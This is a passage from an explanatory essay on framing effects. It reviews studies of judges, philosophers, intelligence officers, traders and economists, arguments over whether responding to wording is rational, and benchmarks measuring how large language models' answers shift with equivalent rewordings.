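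The hiring and firing case is the clearest example of two versions that differ in more than wording. In one version, a 61-year-old man was the only one of five applicants whom a college didn't hire as a dormitory director. In the other, he was the only one of five directors it dismissed. The others were all under 30, and a supervisor had written "Energy? Understanding of today's college students?" next to his name. Rachlinski and Wistrich argue that the note should look worse for an applicant, because the supervisor can only be guessing, whereas a note about an employee may be based on observation. The judges instead leaned toward the dismissed employee, which suggests that sympathy for people who lose their jobs played a part. But a judge could also reasonably find it more suspicious when a college dismisses someone it once thought good enough to hire.

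Rachlinski and Wistrich answer such doubts by arguing that each alternative explanation fits only one case, while the contrast between losses and gains appears in all eight. This is a good argument that judges give extra weight to losses, but a weaker one that they violate invariance. A judge who thinks that taking something from a person is worse than failing to give it holds a consistent moral view, which many legal rules reflect. The view becomes inconsistent only when a change of description alone turns a gain into a loss, as in the vaccine and bankruptcy cases.

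### Specialist judges and long-serving judges

Bankruptcy judges regularly decide whether to close a business or risk letting it try to recover, so the plan for the hardware business was a question from their own field. In *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2007) tested whether this specialization helps judges resist framing. They compared the 18.5-point gap with the 15-point gap from the settlement problem, which generalist judges had answered, and concluded that specialization doesn't help.

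They admit the comparison is clumsy because the two groups answered different questions. The vaccine case, which they had not yet reported, allows a better comparison. Judges, most of them generalists, showed a gap of 17 points on a problem with the same numbers and probabilities, and specialists working on their own subject did no better.

The bankruptcy judges weren't easy to sway in general. A debtor's apology made no detectable difference to their decisions, and neither did a name that suggested the debtor was Black. But they set slightly higher interest rates on a restructured loan when they saw the original rate of 21%, even though they were told it was irrelevant.

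The researchers detected no difference by years on the bench, either among the bankruptcy judges or in the water and sight cases. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because it takes far more people to show that experience changes an effect than to show the effect itself. If half of the 109 bankruptcy judges who answered the framing question were veterans, the margin of error on the difference between the veterans' and newcomers' framing gaps would be about 27 points. Experience could therefore halve the effect without the researchers detecting it.

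Such comparisons can be unclear. In the sight case, medians and averages suggest opposite conclusions about whether experience helps. Among newly elected judges in New York, median damages rose from $1.2 million for the patient who stayed blind to $4 million for the one who went blind. Among members of the American Judges Association, who had typically served for 11 years, the median rose less, from $1.5 million to $2.5 million. But the average award rose by 12% among these experienced judges and by only 4% among the new ones.

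Studies of practising lawyers have produced conflicting results. Russell Korobkin and Guthrie found that framing affected lawyers' views of a settlement much less than students', and that lawyers more often compared expected values. In a negotiation experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues found lawyers just as susceptible to framing as other people. According to Canadian Lawyer, later work by Wistrich and Rachlinski suggests that lawyers often make the same kinds of mistakes as their clients, despite their training and experience.

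### Philosophers

Ethicists often support a theory by appealing to what seems right in an imagined case. Experiments on the general public have found that such judgements shift with irrelevant details. Many philosophers replied with the expertise defence, which holds that evidence about untrained people is a poor guide to the judgements of professionals, who spend their careers examining hypothetical cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a news site for philosophers, points out that this defence is fairly easy to test by giving philosophers the same problems.

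Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities for order effects. These occur when people judge a case differently depending on which other cases they have just read. The scenarios raised well-known ethical questions, such as whether harming someone is worse than letting them come to harm. All three groups showed order effects of similar size. The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

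Order effects leave the description of each case unchanged, so they aren't framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both in a second paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015). They used a version of the disease problem and the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. The philosophers showed substantial framing effects, no smaller than those of other academics.

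This is the most informative study of any profession because it also tested whether reflection and expertise reduce the effect. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about "different ways of describing the case". This is close to telling people how to avoid a framing effect, but it did not reduce the effect. Participants who said they were familiar with framing effects involving losses, had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand, or had expertise in it were no less affected. Some probably overrated their expertise. But the philosophers who knew about framing effects had good reason to recognize the disease problem, and they were no more consistent than the rest.

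Later research is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In a study published in 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though in some cases less than they affected the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann describe the advantage as slight and conclude that it isn't enough to support the expertise defence in its usual form.

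Another study, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, found that philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing inferences that a word usually prompts but that don't fit the context. But they were just as prone as the students to a bias in understanding language that this skill should have prevented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result should count for more here because they tested framing more directly.

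### Intelligence officers and the gist explanation

American intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students in a 2014 paper by the psychologist Valerie Reyna and colleagues. The researchers gave 30 problems in the style of the disease problem to both groups and to adults who had finished college. The agents were also more confident in their choices than the students. The other adults were less susceptible than the agents and about as susceptible as the students, though on some measures they were more susceptible than the students.

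Reyna had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, which she developed with Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people register a problem's exact words and numbers and at the same time extract its gist, the simplest meaning that separates the options. In the disease problem, they choose on the gist alone, which is the contrast between some people and nobody. That contrast favours the sure option when outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when they are described as losses.

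Reyna argues that people rely more on gist as they grow up and gain experience, because gist is usually more useful than exact quantities. Young children, who pay more attention to the quantities, tend to show little or no framing effect of the usual kind. Adults do show one, and by this argument experts who make risky decisions for a living should show a larger one.

A small change to the problem can distinguish fuzzy-trace theory from prospect theory. In the gain version, part of the gamble mentions saving nobody ("2/3 probability that no people will be saved"). In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has no value, so it shouldn't matter whether the problem states this part or only implies it. In fuzzy-trace theory it matters a great deal, because this part supplies the contrast between saving some people and saving none. The framing effect usually shrinks or disappears when experimenters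 leave this part out, and grows when they keep it and leave out the rest of the gamble. When Reyna's team used this kind of change to draw attention to the gist, the students became as susceptible to framing as the agents.

This is good evidence that gist contributes to framing effects. It's less clear that experience in intelligence work made the agents more susceptible. The study included only a few dozen agents, and because they had chosen the career and passed its selection process, they may have thought this way before they were hired. Age alone is an unlikely explanation, because the adults outside intelligence work resembled the students more than the agents. But experience doesn't seem to strengthen the effect in general, since philosophers were no more susceptible than other academics, and the doctors in Geneva were no more susceptible than their patients.

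### Traders and economists

The best evidence that experience helps comes from markets and mostly concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more after coming to own it. In a well-known experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, students would pay a median of $2.87 for a university mug, but students who already had one wanted $7.12 to give it up. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the economist John List as evidence that experts show less of this loss aversion.

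List ran an experiment at a sports card and memorabilia market. He gave people one of two souvenirs at random, then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half should swap. Close to half of the professional dealers did, compared with roughly a quarter of ordinary visitors, and visitors who traded often were far more likely to swap than those who rarely traded. People who dislike parting with things may avoid becoming traders, so List also tested whether experience itself played a role and concluded that it did.

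This is encouraging, but List changed what people owned, not how he described it. His result shows that practice can weaken someone's attachment to a starting point. Professional traders can also do worse than beginners. In a 2005 study, List and Michael Haigh offered a series of favourable bets to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Both groups bet less when they saw the result of every round than when they saw the results of several rounds together, apparently because they noticed more of the losses. The difference was larger among the traders.

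A field experiment with economists, using real money, comes closer to a true framing test. Simon Gächter and colleagues told some people registering for a conference that they would pay a penalty for registering late, and told others that they would get a discount for registering early. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich's summary, 93% of the graduate students met the deadline when told of the penalty, and 67% when told of the discount. The frame had no effect on the professors. They may have understood that the two schemes were the same, but they may also have cared less about the fee or had a university to pay it.

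### Why practice may not be enough

Experts are therefore a poor standard for resisting framing effects. In the studies that compared a profession with other people on equivalent descriptions, philosophers and doctors were about as susceptible as everyone else, and intelligence agents were more susceptible. The main exceptions were the economics professors and Roswarski's physicians in the lung cancer problem. A language model that matched the typical expert would still change its answers when someone reworded the question.

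How professionals learn may explain much of this. A dealer who overvalues his own stock loses sales and can see why. A judge reads one description of a case and never finds out whether she would have decided differently after reading another, so even thirty years of practice don't show her when the description swayed her. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich argue that when experts outperform laypeople, it is usually because they follow a rule of their profession, not because they have faced the same decision many times. Civil engineers, for example, learn to add a safety margin beyond what their own judgement suggests.

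Slower thinking is another possible remedy. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argue that judges mostly decide by intuition and only sometimes override it by deliberating. They recommend giving judges more time, requiring written opinions and using checklists. Extra time probably would not reduce framing effects, since a delay and a hint about other descriptions did not reduce these effects in philosophers, who deliberate for a living. A checklist that made judges write down both the amount paid and the amount left unpaid would be more specific, but many people give inconsistent answers to the disease problem even after seeing both versions.

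Courts have a partial safeguard against framing, because each side's lawyer can offer the description that suits the client. Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that the two descriptions cancel out. In about a third of cases at least one side has no lawyer, and judges often decide on warrants and emergency orders after hearing only one side. Even when both sides have lawyers, one may be much better than the other, and the first description the judge hears may have the most influence. All the judges in these experiments read short summaries with no lawyers present, so the size of the effect in real rulings is unknown.

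## When is it reasonable to respond to the wording?

Tversky and Kahneman regarded framing effects as errors. In their 1986 paper, they treated invariance as a condition that any theory of rational choice must meet. Because people violate it so reliably, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory can describe both how people should choose and how they do. By this standard, the doctors, judges and philosophers in the studies above made a mistake whenever the wording alone swayed them.

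In their review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) see framing effects as a sensible reaction to messages that convey different things. If they are right, a person or model that ignored wording completely would sometimes miss useful information.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie (2008) distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener also learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but people tend to call a glass half empty if it was full before and half full if it was empty before.

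Suppose a speaker calls a glass "half empty" 60% of the time if it started full and 20% of the time if it started empty, and otherwise says "half full". (These numbers are invented.) A listener who thinks both starting points equally likely can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that the glass started full:

- After hearing "half empty", it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.
- After hearing "half full", it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%.

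"Half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but they support different conclusions about whether the glass was full or empty before. "Half empty" is the stronger clue because the speaker, like most people, usually describes glasses by how full they are. If the speaker were equally likely to use either phrase whatever the glass's history, the listener would learn nothing about that history from the choice.

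Sher and McKenzie showed that speakers do choose words in this way. They had people roll a six-sided die six times and report the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of people reported the number of black rolls if black was the rarer color on their die, compared with 36% if it was the more common one. A listener who initially thought both dice equally likely, and then heard the number of black rolls, could be 70% sure that black was the rarer color.

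Listeners pick up on these clues. In another experiment, people had a full cup of water and an empty cup. The experimenter asked them for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup", and they poured water from one to the other until both were half full. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full, and their answers to later questions showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

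The same reasoning applies to a patient who hears that a treatment has a 50% survival rate and doesn't know whether that is good. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people who read about a 50% survival rate were more likely than those who read about a 50% mortality rate to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients. Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record, people were more likely to mention its successes if the team was impressive than if it was incompetent, even though the success rate was the same.

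*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment that tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. People valued a basketball player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower after reading "made". A third group read both figures for the player, along with one of the second group's estimates. Their ratings differed in much the same way as the first group's, even though none of them had read a one-sided description.

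People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what was normal. They were as susceptible as everyone else on a question about a medical treatment. Some apparent expert resistance to framing may therefore just be knowledge of the usual figures.

### Where this defense runs out

In most framing experiments the researchers assign the wording at random, so it carries no information. McKenzie and colleagues accept this, but participants usually don't know it, so it is reasonable for them to interpret the wording as they would in conversation. This justifies only the direction in which their answers shift. The experiments don't show that people shift by the amount Bayes' rule implies.

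The defense also depends on the speaker's motives. A butcher who wants to sell beef will call it 75% lean whether or not it is leaner than other beef, so a customer who knows this should learn little from the wording.

Information leakage, as Sher and McKenzie call it, also doesn't explain the Geneva doctors' responses well. The doctors saw the results for both the old and the new drug, so they didn't need to guess what was normal. They also liked the new drug more when they read about mortality, although under this explanation a positive description should have made it look better.

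The evidence on the disease problem is thin. In 2008, Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to an imaginary committee. 81% of those who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who had thought both preferences equally likely could be 63% confident that the speaker favored the sure option after hearing "saved".

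But most of these people described the gamble the same way, with a chance that 600 are saved and a chance that 600 die. The standard problem uses the same frame for both options. To justify the usual response, someone would have to show that speakers who use "saved" for both programs tend to have a good reason to favor the sure one. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown this.

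### Does "200 people" mean "at least 200 people"?

Another argument is that many readers don't think the two versions of the disease problem state the same facts. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) says that people often use a number to mean a minimum. Some judges may have read the bankruptcy plans this way. If people read the disease problem this way too, the sure option saves at least 200 people in the gain frame and at most 200 in the loss frame, so they have good reason to take it in the first and gamble in the second.

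Mandel tested this in 2014 with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. 64% of participants said they had read the number in the sure option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only those who had read it as "at least" showed the usual framing effect. When he stated both how many would be saved and how many would not, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", only 24% read the number as "at least", and the frame had no detectable effect on choices. But participants reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the one that justified their choice.

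If this reading causes the framing effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove it. Mandel found that "exactly" halved the gap, but he had only about 38 people in each group, and a reduction of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word (*Exactly*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in his classes for years and seen the effect every time.

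Mandel's own later work supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) used "exactly" in a problem about a failing $600 investment and still found a framing effect, first in students and then in online workers.

The largest test of complete descriptions is *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). DeKay gave 1,697 American adults problems about disease, drought, investment and wildfire, and varied which parts of each outcome the descriptions mentioned.

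| Experiment | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Mandel and Kapler, students, with "exactly" | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| Mandel and Kapler, online workers, with "exactly" | 65% | 48% | 17 points |
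| DeKay, standard wording | 76% | 52% | 24 points |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

Complete descriptions cut the gap in DeKay's study by more than half but didn't remove it. Earlier studies typically found no effect with complete descriptions, perhaps because fewer than 100 people read those descriptions in most of the studies.

The "at least" reading probably explains part of the framing effect, but it's hard to tell how much. Complete descriptions rule out that reading, but they also show everyone both the good and bad sides of the sure option, which could itself reduce the effect.

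### Is invariance a general rule of rationality?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks it can be reasonable to respond to the wording. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) criticizes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use framing effects to argue that governments should gently steer people's choices. In one of their examples, a doctor can tell a patient considering heart surgery either that 90% of patients are alive after five years or that 10% are dead. Thaler and Sunstein think the patient should ignore the difference in wording.

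Gigerenzer replies that neither figure is enough for a decision, because the patient also needs to know how many people survive without surgery. If the doctor doesn't say, the patient has to guess, and the doctor's wording is a clue. In McKenzie and Nelson's experiments, 80% to 94% of people chose the survival wording when fewer patients would survive without the treatment, and they chose it less often when more would. Gigerenzer concludes that people should judge reasoning by how well it works in its environment, and that logical consistency is only one tool among several. For a listener, that environment includes speakers who have reasons for what they say.

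This is a good argument against requiring people to treat all logically equivalent statements alike, but it doesn't justify responding to wording that you know carries no information. Sher and McKenzie, whose experiments Gigerenzer relies on, keep a revised version of invariance that requires the same decision whenever two descriptions convey the same information. Gigerenzer also acknowledges that his analysis doesn't fit every framing effect.

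He adds that a review of hundreds of framing studies found none in which the effect harmed people's health or finances. This offers limited reassurance, because most framing studies use imaginary choices, which can't harm anyone. He recommends giving both figures, as in "90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead". This is sensible and takes little effort, although DeKay's results suggest that it would reduce framing effects without eliminating them.

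### Can one outcome deserve two attitudes?

In the opening section of *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that a person can know that two descriptions refer to the same outcome and still reasonably feel differently about it depending on the description. He defends only some framing effects this way.

An example from Jean-Paul Sartre, which McKenzie and colleagues use to explain conflicts of values, shows how this could happen. A student must decide whether to leave the country to fight the Nazis or stay home to support his mother. He may prefer joining the fight to staying home, and staying home to abandoning his mother. Yet joining the fight and abandoning his mother are the same act, so his preferences seem circular. Bermúdez sees the ability to move between such perspectives as part of being rational, because someone who uses only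 one misses something that matters.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. The student likes one aspect of leaving and dislikes another, and ordinary decision theory allows him to weigh the two. This reply seems right about the final decision. Once the student has considered both descriptions, he has no reason to favor the most recent one. Bermúdez's argument gives people a good reason to look at a choice in several ways, but little reason to accept whichever description they see first. He doesn't use it to explain simple cases such as the disease problem.

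In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, a commentary on Bermúdez's article, Sher and McKenzie offer a different defense. They argue that invariance assumes a rational person can always rank the options, but people's values are often too vague for that. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. If she can have either the hat or $15, her values don't determine which to take, and they still don't if the cash rises to $16. If one wording leads her to take the hat and another leads her to take the cash, neither choice is a mistake.

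This works for single choices but can fail when several are combined. Suppose one wording leads her to take a hat instead of $16, and another leads her to take $14 instead of a second, identical hat. She ends up with a hat and $14, when the opposite choices would have given her a hat and $16. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations can be errors but doubt that they matter much outside the laboratory. These errors seem more likely to matter for a hospital or an AI system that makes thousands of similar decisions.

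### Do people disown their shifts?

Kahneman eventually wrote, in 2000, that the people making the choices should consider both versions of a problem and decide whether the differences justify choosing differently. He and Tversky believed that most people would want to be consistent, but they reported no figures.

Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem whether they should have treated the two versions alike. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

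McKenzie and colleagues had people rate beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% rated the two differently. When the researchers showed everyone both descriptions side by side and let them revise, only 15% of participants changed their ratings. In a version of the disease problem, about 20% of participants changed their choice with the frame. Those participants rated the reasonableness of such a change at 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), while the others rated it at 0.1. Arguments for and against invariance made almost no difference to these ratings.

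Some people may defend an inconsistency because they don't want to admit a mistake. A 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck used a different approach and got rather different results. Still, researchers can't assume that people would consider their own shifts mistakes, so they need to ask.

### A test for when a shift is an error

These arguments suggest a test that works for both people and machines. A shift between two descriptions is an error when all three of these conditions hold:

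1. The chooser has all the relevant facts, including what would happen otherwise, and understands the numbers as intended.
2. No informed speaker chose the frame.
3. The chooser would disown the shift on seeing both versions.

Researchers can satisfy the second condition by choosing the wording at random and telling the participant or model that it was random. The third condition is harder to check for a language model, because its answer about its own shift may also depend on the question's wording. The people who rely on the model should therefore also judge whether they can accept the shift. When a condition fails, the shift may still be a bad decision, but the change of wording alone doesn't prove it.

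Suppose a hospital's software shows doctors the results of an operation next to the results without it. The operation's results appear as either survival or mortality rates, chosen at random. A doctor recommends the operation more often when she sees survival rates. She has the facts she needs either way, and the wording carries no extra information because it is random. If she saw both versions, she would probably not want her patients' treatment to depend on a random setting, and in that case the shift in her recommendations is an error.

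If she thought a colleague had written the entry, her inference would be reasonable but wrong, and the hospital should fix the display. A model reading the record may be in the same position, because the text may not show who or what chose the wording.

When a colleague wrote the entry, its wording can be evidence of their opinion. Giuliani et al. cite research on real cancer consultations in which doctors' use of survival or mortality wording varied with the treatment they were proposing. But if the entry also states a recommendation, the wording adds little, and a reader who responds to both may count the same opinion twice.

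A doctor or model should give the same figures to a patient who asks "What are my chances of dying?" as to one who asks about the chances of surviving. The patient usually knows less about the operation than the doctor does, so the wording of the question is not evidence about how dangerous the operation is.

The patient knows their own fears and priorities better than anyone else. In the lung cancer problem, for example, a strong fear of dying in the operating room is a good reason to choose radiation. A single word is only weak evidence of such a fear, so the adviser should ask the patient about it before changing the recommendation.

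## Do larger models depend less on wording?

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published experiments in which they gave tests like these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as if it were a human participant. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) describes three chatbots that each chose one program in the gain frame of the disease problem and the other in the loss frame. A retest that August found that an updated version of one of them, Google's Bard, gave the same answer in both frames.

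Bard's improvement doesn't show that size helps, because Google may have changed the training too. Better evidence comes from families of models that one company trains in similar ways at several sizes. Within these families, larger models usually depend less on wording, but most comparisons involve models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Among the strongest commercial models, whose makers rarely publish their size, there is no clear order.

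### Choosing between two surgeons

The largest study, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The researchers wrote 220 scenarios with help from psychologists and varied the names, numbers and amount of detail. In one framing example, the model chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. A model that picks the second surgeon shows the bias, because 11% mortality means 89% success.

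Items like this test whether a positive label distracts a model from a short calculation, rather than testing for framing invariance. The two surgeons differ, and a model can find the better one by subtracting 11 from 100, whereas no calculation can settle which program to choose in the disease problem.

The table gives the share of framing answers that showed the bias, which is one minus the study's "resistance score". Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

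| Family | Share of biased answers, by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.5: 70%; 1.5: 87%; 3: 65%; 7: 64%; 14: 64%; 32: 40%; 72: 44% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (Meta) | 1: 74%; 3: 71%; 8: 59%; 70: 41% |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2: 71%; 9: 84%; 27: 59% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1: 51%; 4: 68%; 12: 57% |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 7: 74%; 13: 47% |
| Falcon 3 (Technology Innovation Institute) | 3: 53%; 7: 64%; 10: 54% |
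| Phi 3.5 and Phi 4 (Microsoft) | 3.8: 74%; 14: 18% |

In five of the seven families, the largest model gave fewer biased answers than the smallest. But the decline wasn't steady. Qwen2.5 hardly changed between 3 and 14 billion parameters, then improved by 24 points at 32 billion.

The study counts irrelevant answers as unbiased, so a model too weak to follow the question can appear to resist framing. This may be why the smallest Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 models did best in their families.

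Training matters at least as much as size. Phi-4 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 are the same size, but Phi-4 gave biased answers 18% of the time and Qwen2.5 64%. Meta's Llama 3.3 and the largest Llama 3.1 in the study both have 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3 gave biased answers 30% of the time and Llama 3.1 41%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller "mini" version had similar rates, 19% and 20.5%. Across all the models, size accounted for about 12% of the variation in framing scores and reasoning training for about 22%.

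The amount of detail in the prompt also made a difference. The average share of biased framing answers fell from 53% with the least detailed prompts to 44% with a more detailed version. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had no detectable effect.

### What the 39.5% figure means

Knipper and colleagues describe the benefit of size in two incompatible ways. They write in the abstract that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in the introduction that size reduces bias by "up to 39.5%".

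The tables don't support either version. Averaged over all eight biases, the worst model gave biased answers 57.3% of the time and the best 17.8%. The number almost certainly comes from the difference between these rates, which is 39.5 percentage points. That difference isn't a share of cases, and the relative reduction is 69%.

It isn't a good measure of the effect of size either, because the worst model was the smallest Qwen2.5 and the best was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model whose size is secret. Within Qwen2.5 alone, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters reduced the average by about 27 points.

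The researchers also conclude that the benefit of size levels off above 32 billion parameters, but their evidence is weak. They report that 56% of the improvement comes between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, which leaves 44% for larger models, even though the largest model of known size in the study has little more than twice that many parameters. On framing, the two largest Qwen2.5 models fit the claim, since the bias rose slightly from 40% to 44%, but they are only one pair.

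### A single word in an arithmetic question

*More or Less Wrong* (2025), a second study of questions with right answers, found that larger models resist some cues but not others. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi wrote 300 problems that give amounts for two people, such as hours spent on housework, and ask whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. They asked each question neutrally and also with a cue containing "more", "less" or "equal". They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families, with one-word answers and with written reasoning.

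The study measured how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. "More" is wrong for 213 of the 300 problems. In the one-word test without a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "more" to 26% of those 213, and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to 93%. The cue "more" could therefore raise Qwen's rate by at most 7 points, so a high error rate after the cue does not necessarily mean a large framing effect.

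With the cues, the smaller models often gave the suggested wrong answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the larger models in their families, did so at most 55% of the time, except when a sentence hinted that the amounts were equal. The word "more" swayed the larger models less than the smaller ones, but "equal" swayed them more. The researchers' choice of word can therefore affect which model looks steadier.

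Some of the cues also do more than reword the question. One kind states that the first person often spends more. A reader could take this as evidence, although the numbers in the problem determine the answer.

*FramingQA* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested nine models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. Some had high average accuracy but almost no robustness when the researchers combined several changes of framing. However, the questions contain false assumptions, so a model can fail by accepting one of them, which is a different fault from responding differently to equivalent descriptions.

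### Voting on who survives

Larger models are better at arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that they are less easily distracted from it. Choices without a right answer are a harder test. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave one such choice to 82 models from 11 families. Each model answered 20 times for each of two wordings.

- The individual wording says that every living human must choose between A and B. It continues: "If you choose option A, you will survive." If you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B, you will die.
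- The group wording says that if more than half of people choose A, "those who chose Option B will die". It continues: "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive."

Both wordings add that everyone will learn the result of the vote, and both ask what the model would choose if it were a living person. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the group wording, a difference of 64.5 percentage points.

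Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent. They are close, but each leaves something out.

| Your vote | Majority | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | You survive | Not stated |
| A | B | You survive | You survive |
| B | A | You die | You die |
| B | B | Not stated | You survive |

Most readers would fill both gaps the same way and end up with the same rules. (An exact tie is also unclear, but it hardly matters with billions of voters.) The gaps still affect how attractive each option looks. The individual wording leaves out the main reason to choose B, which is that it can save everyone, and the group wording leaves out the guarantee that people who choose A are safe.

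The standard disease problem has similar omissions, and complete descriptions more than halved the framing gap in DeKay's study. Wang and Zhang didn't test a version that states all four outcomes, so part of the 64.5 points may come from what each wording omits.

The study can't show a trend with size because it reports totals for each model family and doesn't list the models. However, the three Mistral models never chose B with the individual wording and always chose it with the group wording. The 14 Claude models did the same whenever they gave a valid answer, although they failed to give one in more than a quarter of trials. So within each of these two families, no model's valid answers depended less on the wording than another's, whatever their sizes.

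The families differed a lot. Llama models went from 0% to 85%, Gemini models from 0% to 37.5%, and DeepSeek models only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. The 20 repetitions add less information than 20 independent trials would, because the researchers set the temperature so low that a model would usually repeat its answer. Three DeepSeek models are also too few to show much about that family in general. The shift was also much smaller in trials with visible reasoning switched on, from 0.3% to 25.4%, but those trials may have come from different models than the others.

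### Answering "no" to opposite questions

Moral questions allow a simpler test. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes the action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often failed to do this.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas, then ran a second study with 490 people. They report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse the decision. The human participants did not have this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports the same contrast in more natural situations.

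The models also favored inaction over action more strongly than people did. *OMIT the Action* (2026) treats this omission bias as a kind of framing effect, but causing harm and allowing it are different acts, so judging them differently doesn't violate invariance. The yes–no bias is a better test of framing because the action stays the same when the wording changes. The paper also criticizes the earlier evidence on models for using only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few model families.

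These are among the few results that compare models directly with people, and people did better. But they don't settle the question for moral judgment in general. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgments also shift with wording and order, and that it is still unclear whether models' judgments shift more.

### Is it the verdict, the word or the position?

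A model's "no" could reflect disapproval, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for whichever answer comes last. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' morals were invalid.

Huang (2026) separated these explanations in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study tested ten commercial models in 23 settings on 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials.

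Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports a course of action when support means answering "yes", and let p₋ be the probability that it supports the same action when support means answering "no". The gap is p₊ − p₋, which is zero for a consistent model. A model that answers "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its gap is −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its thinking step off, had a gap of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang's figures imply a gap of −0.49 when "no" came first. They divide the original gap into two parts:

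- The pull toward the word "no" is the average of the two gaps, (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70.
- The pull toward whichever answer comes last is half their difference, (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21.

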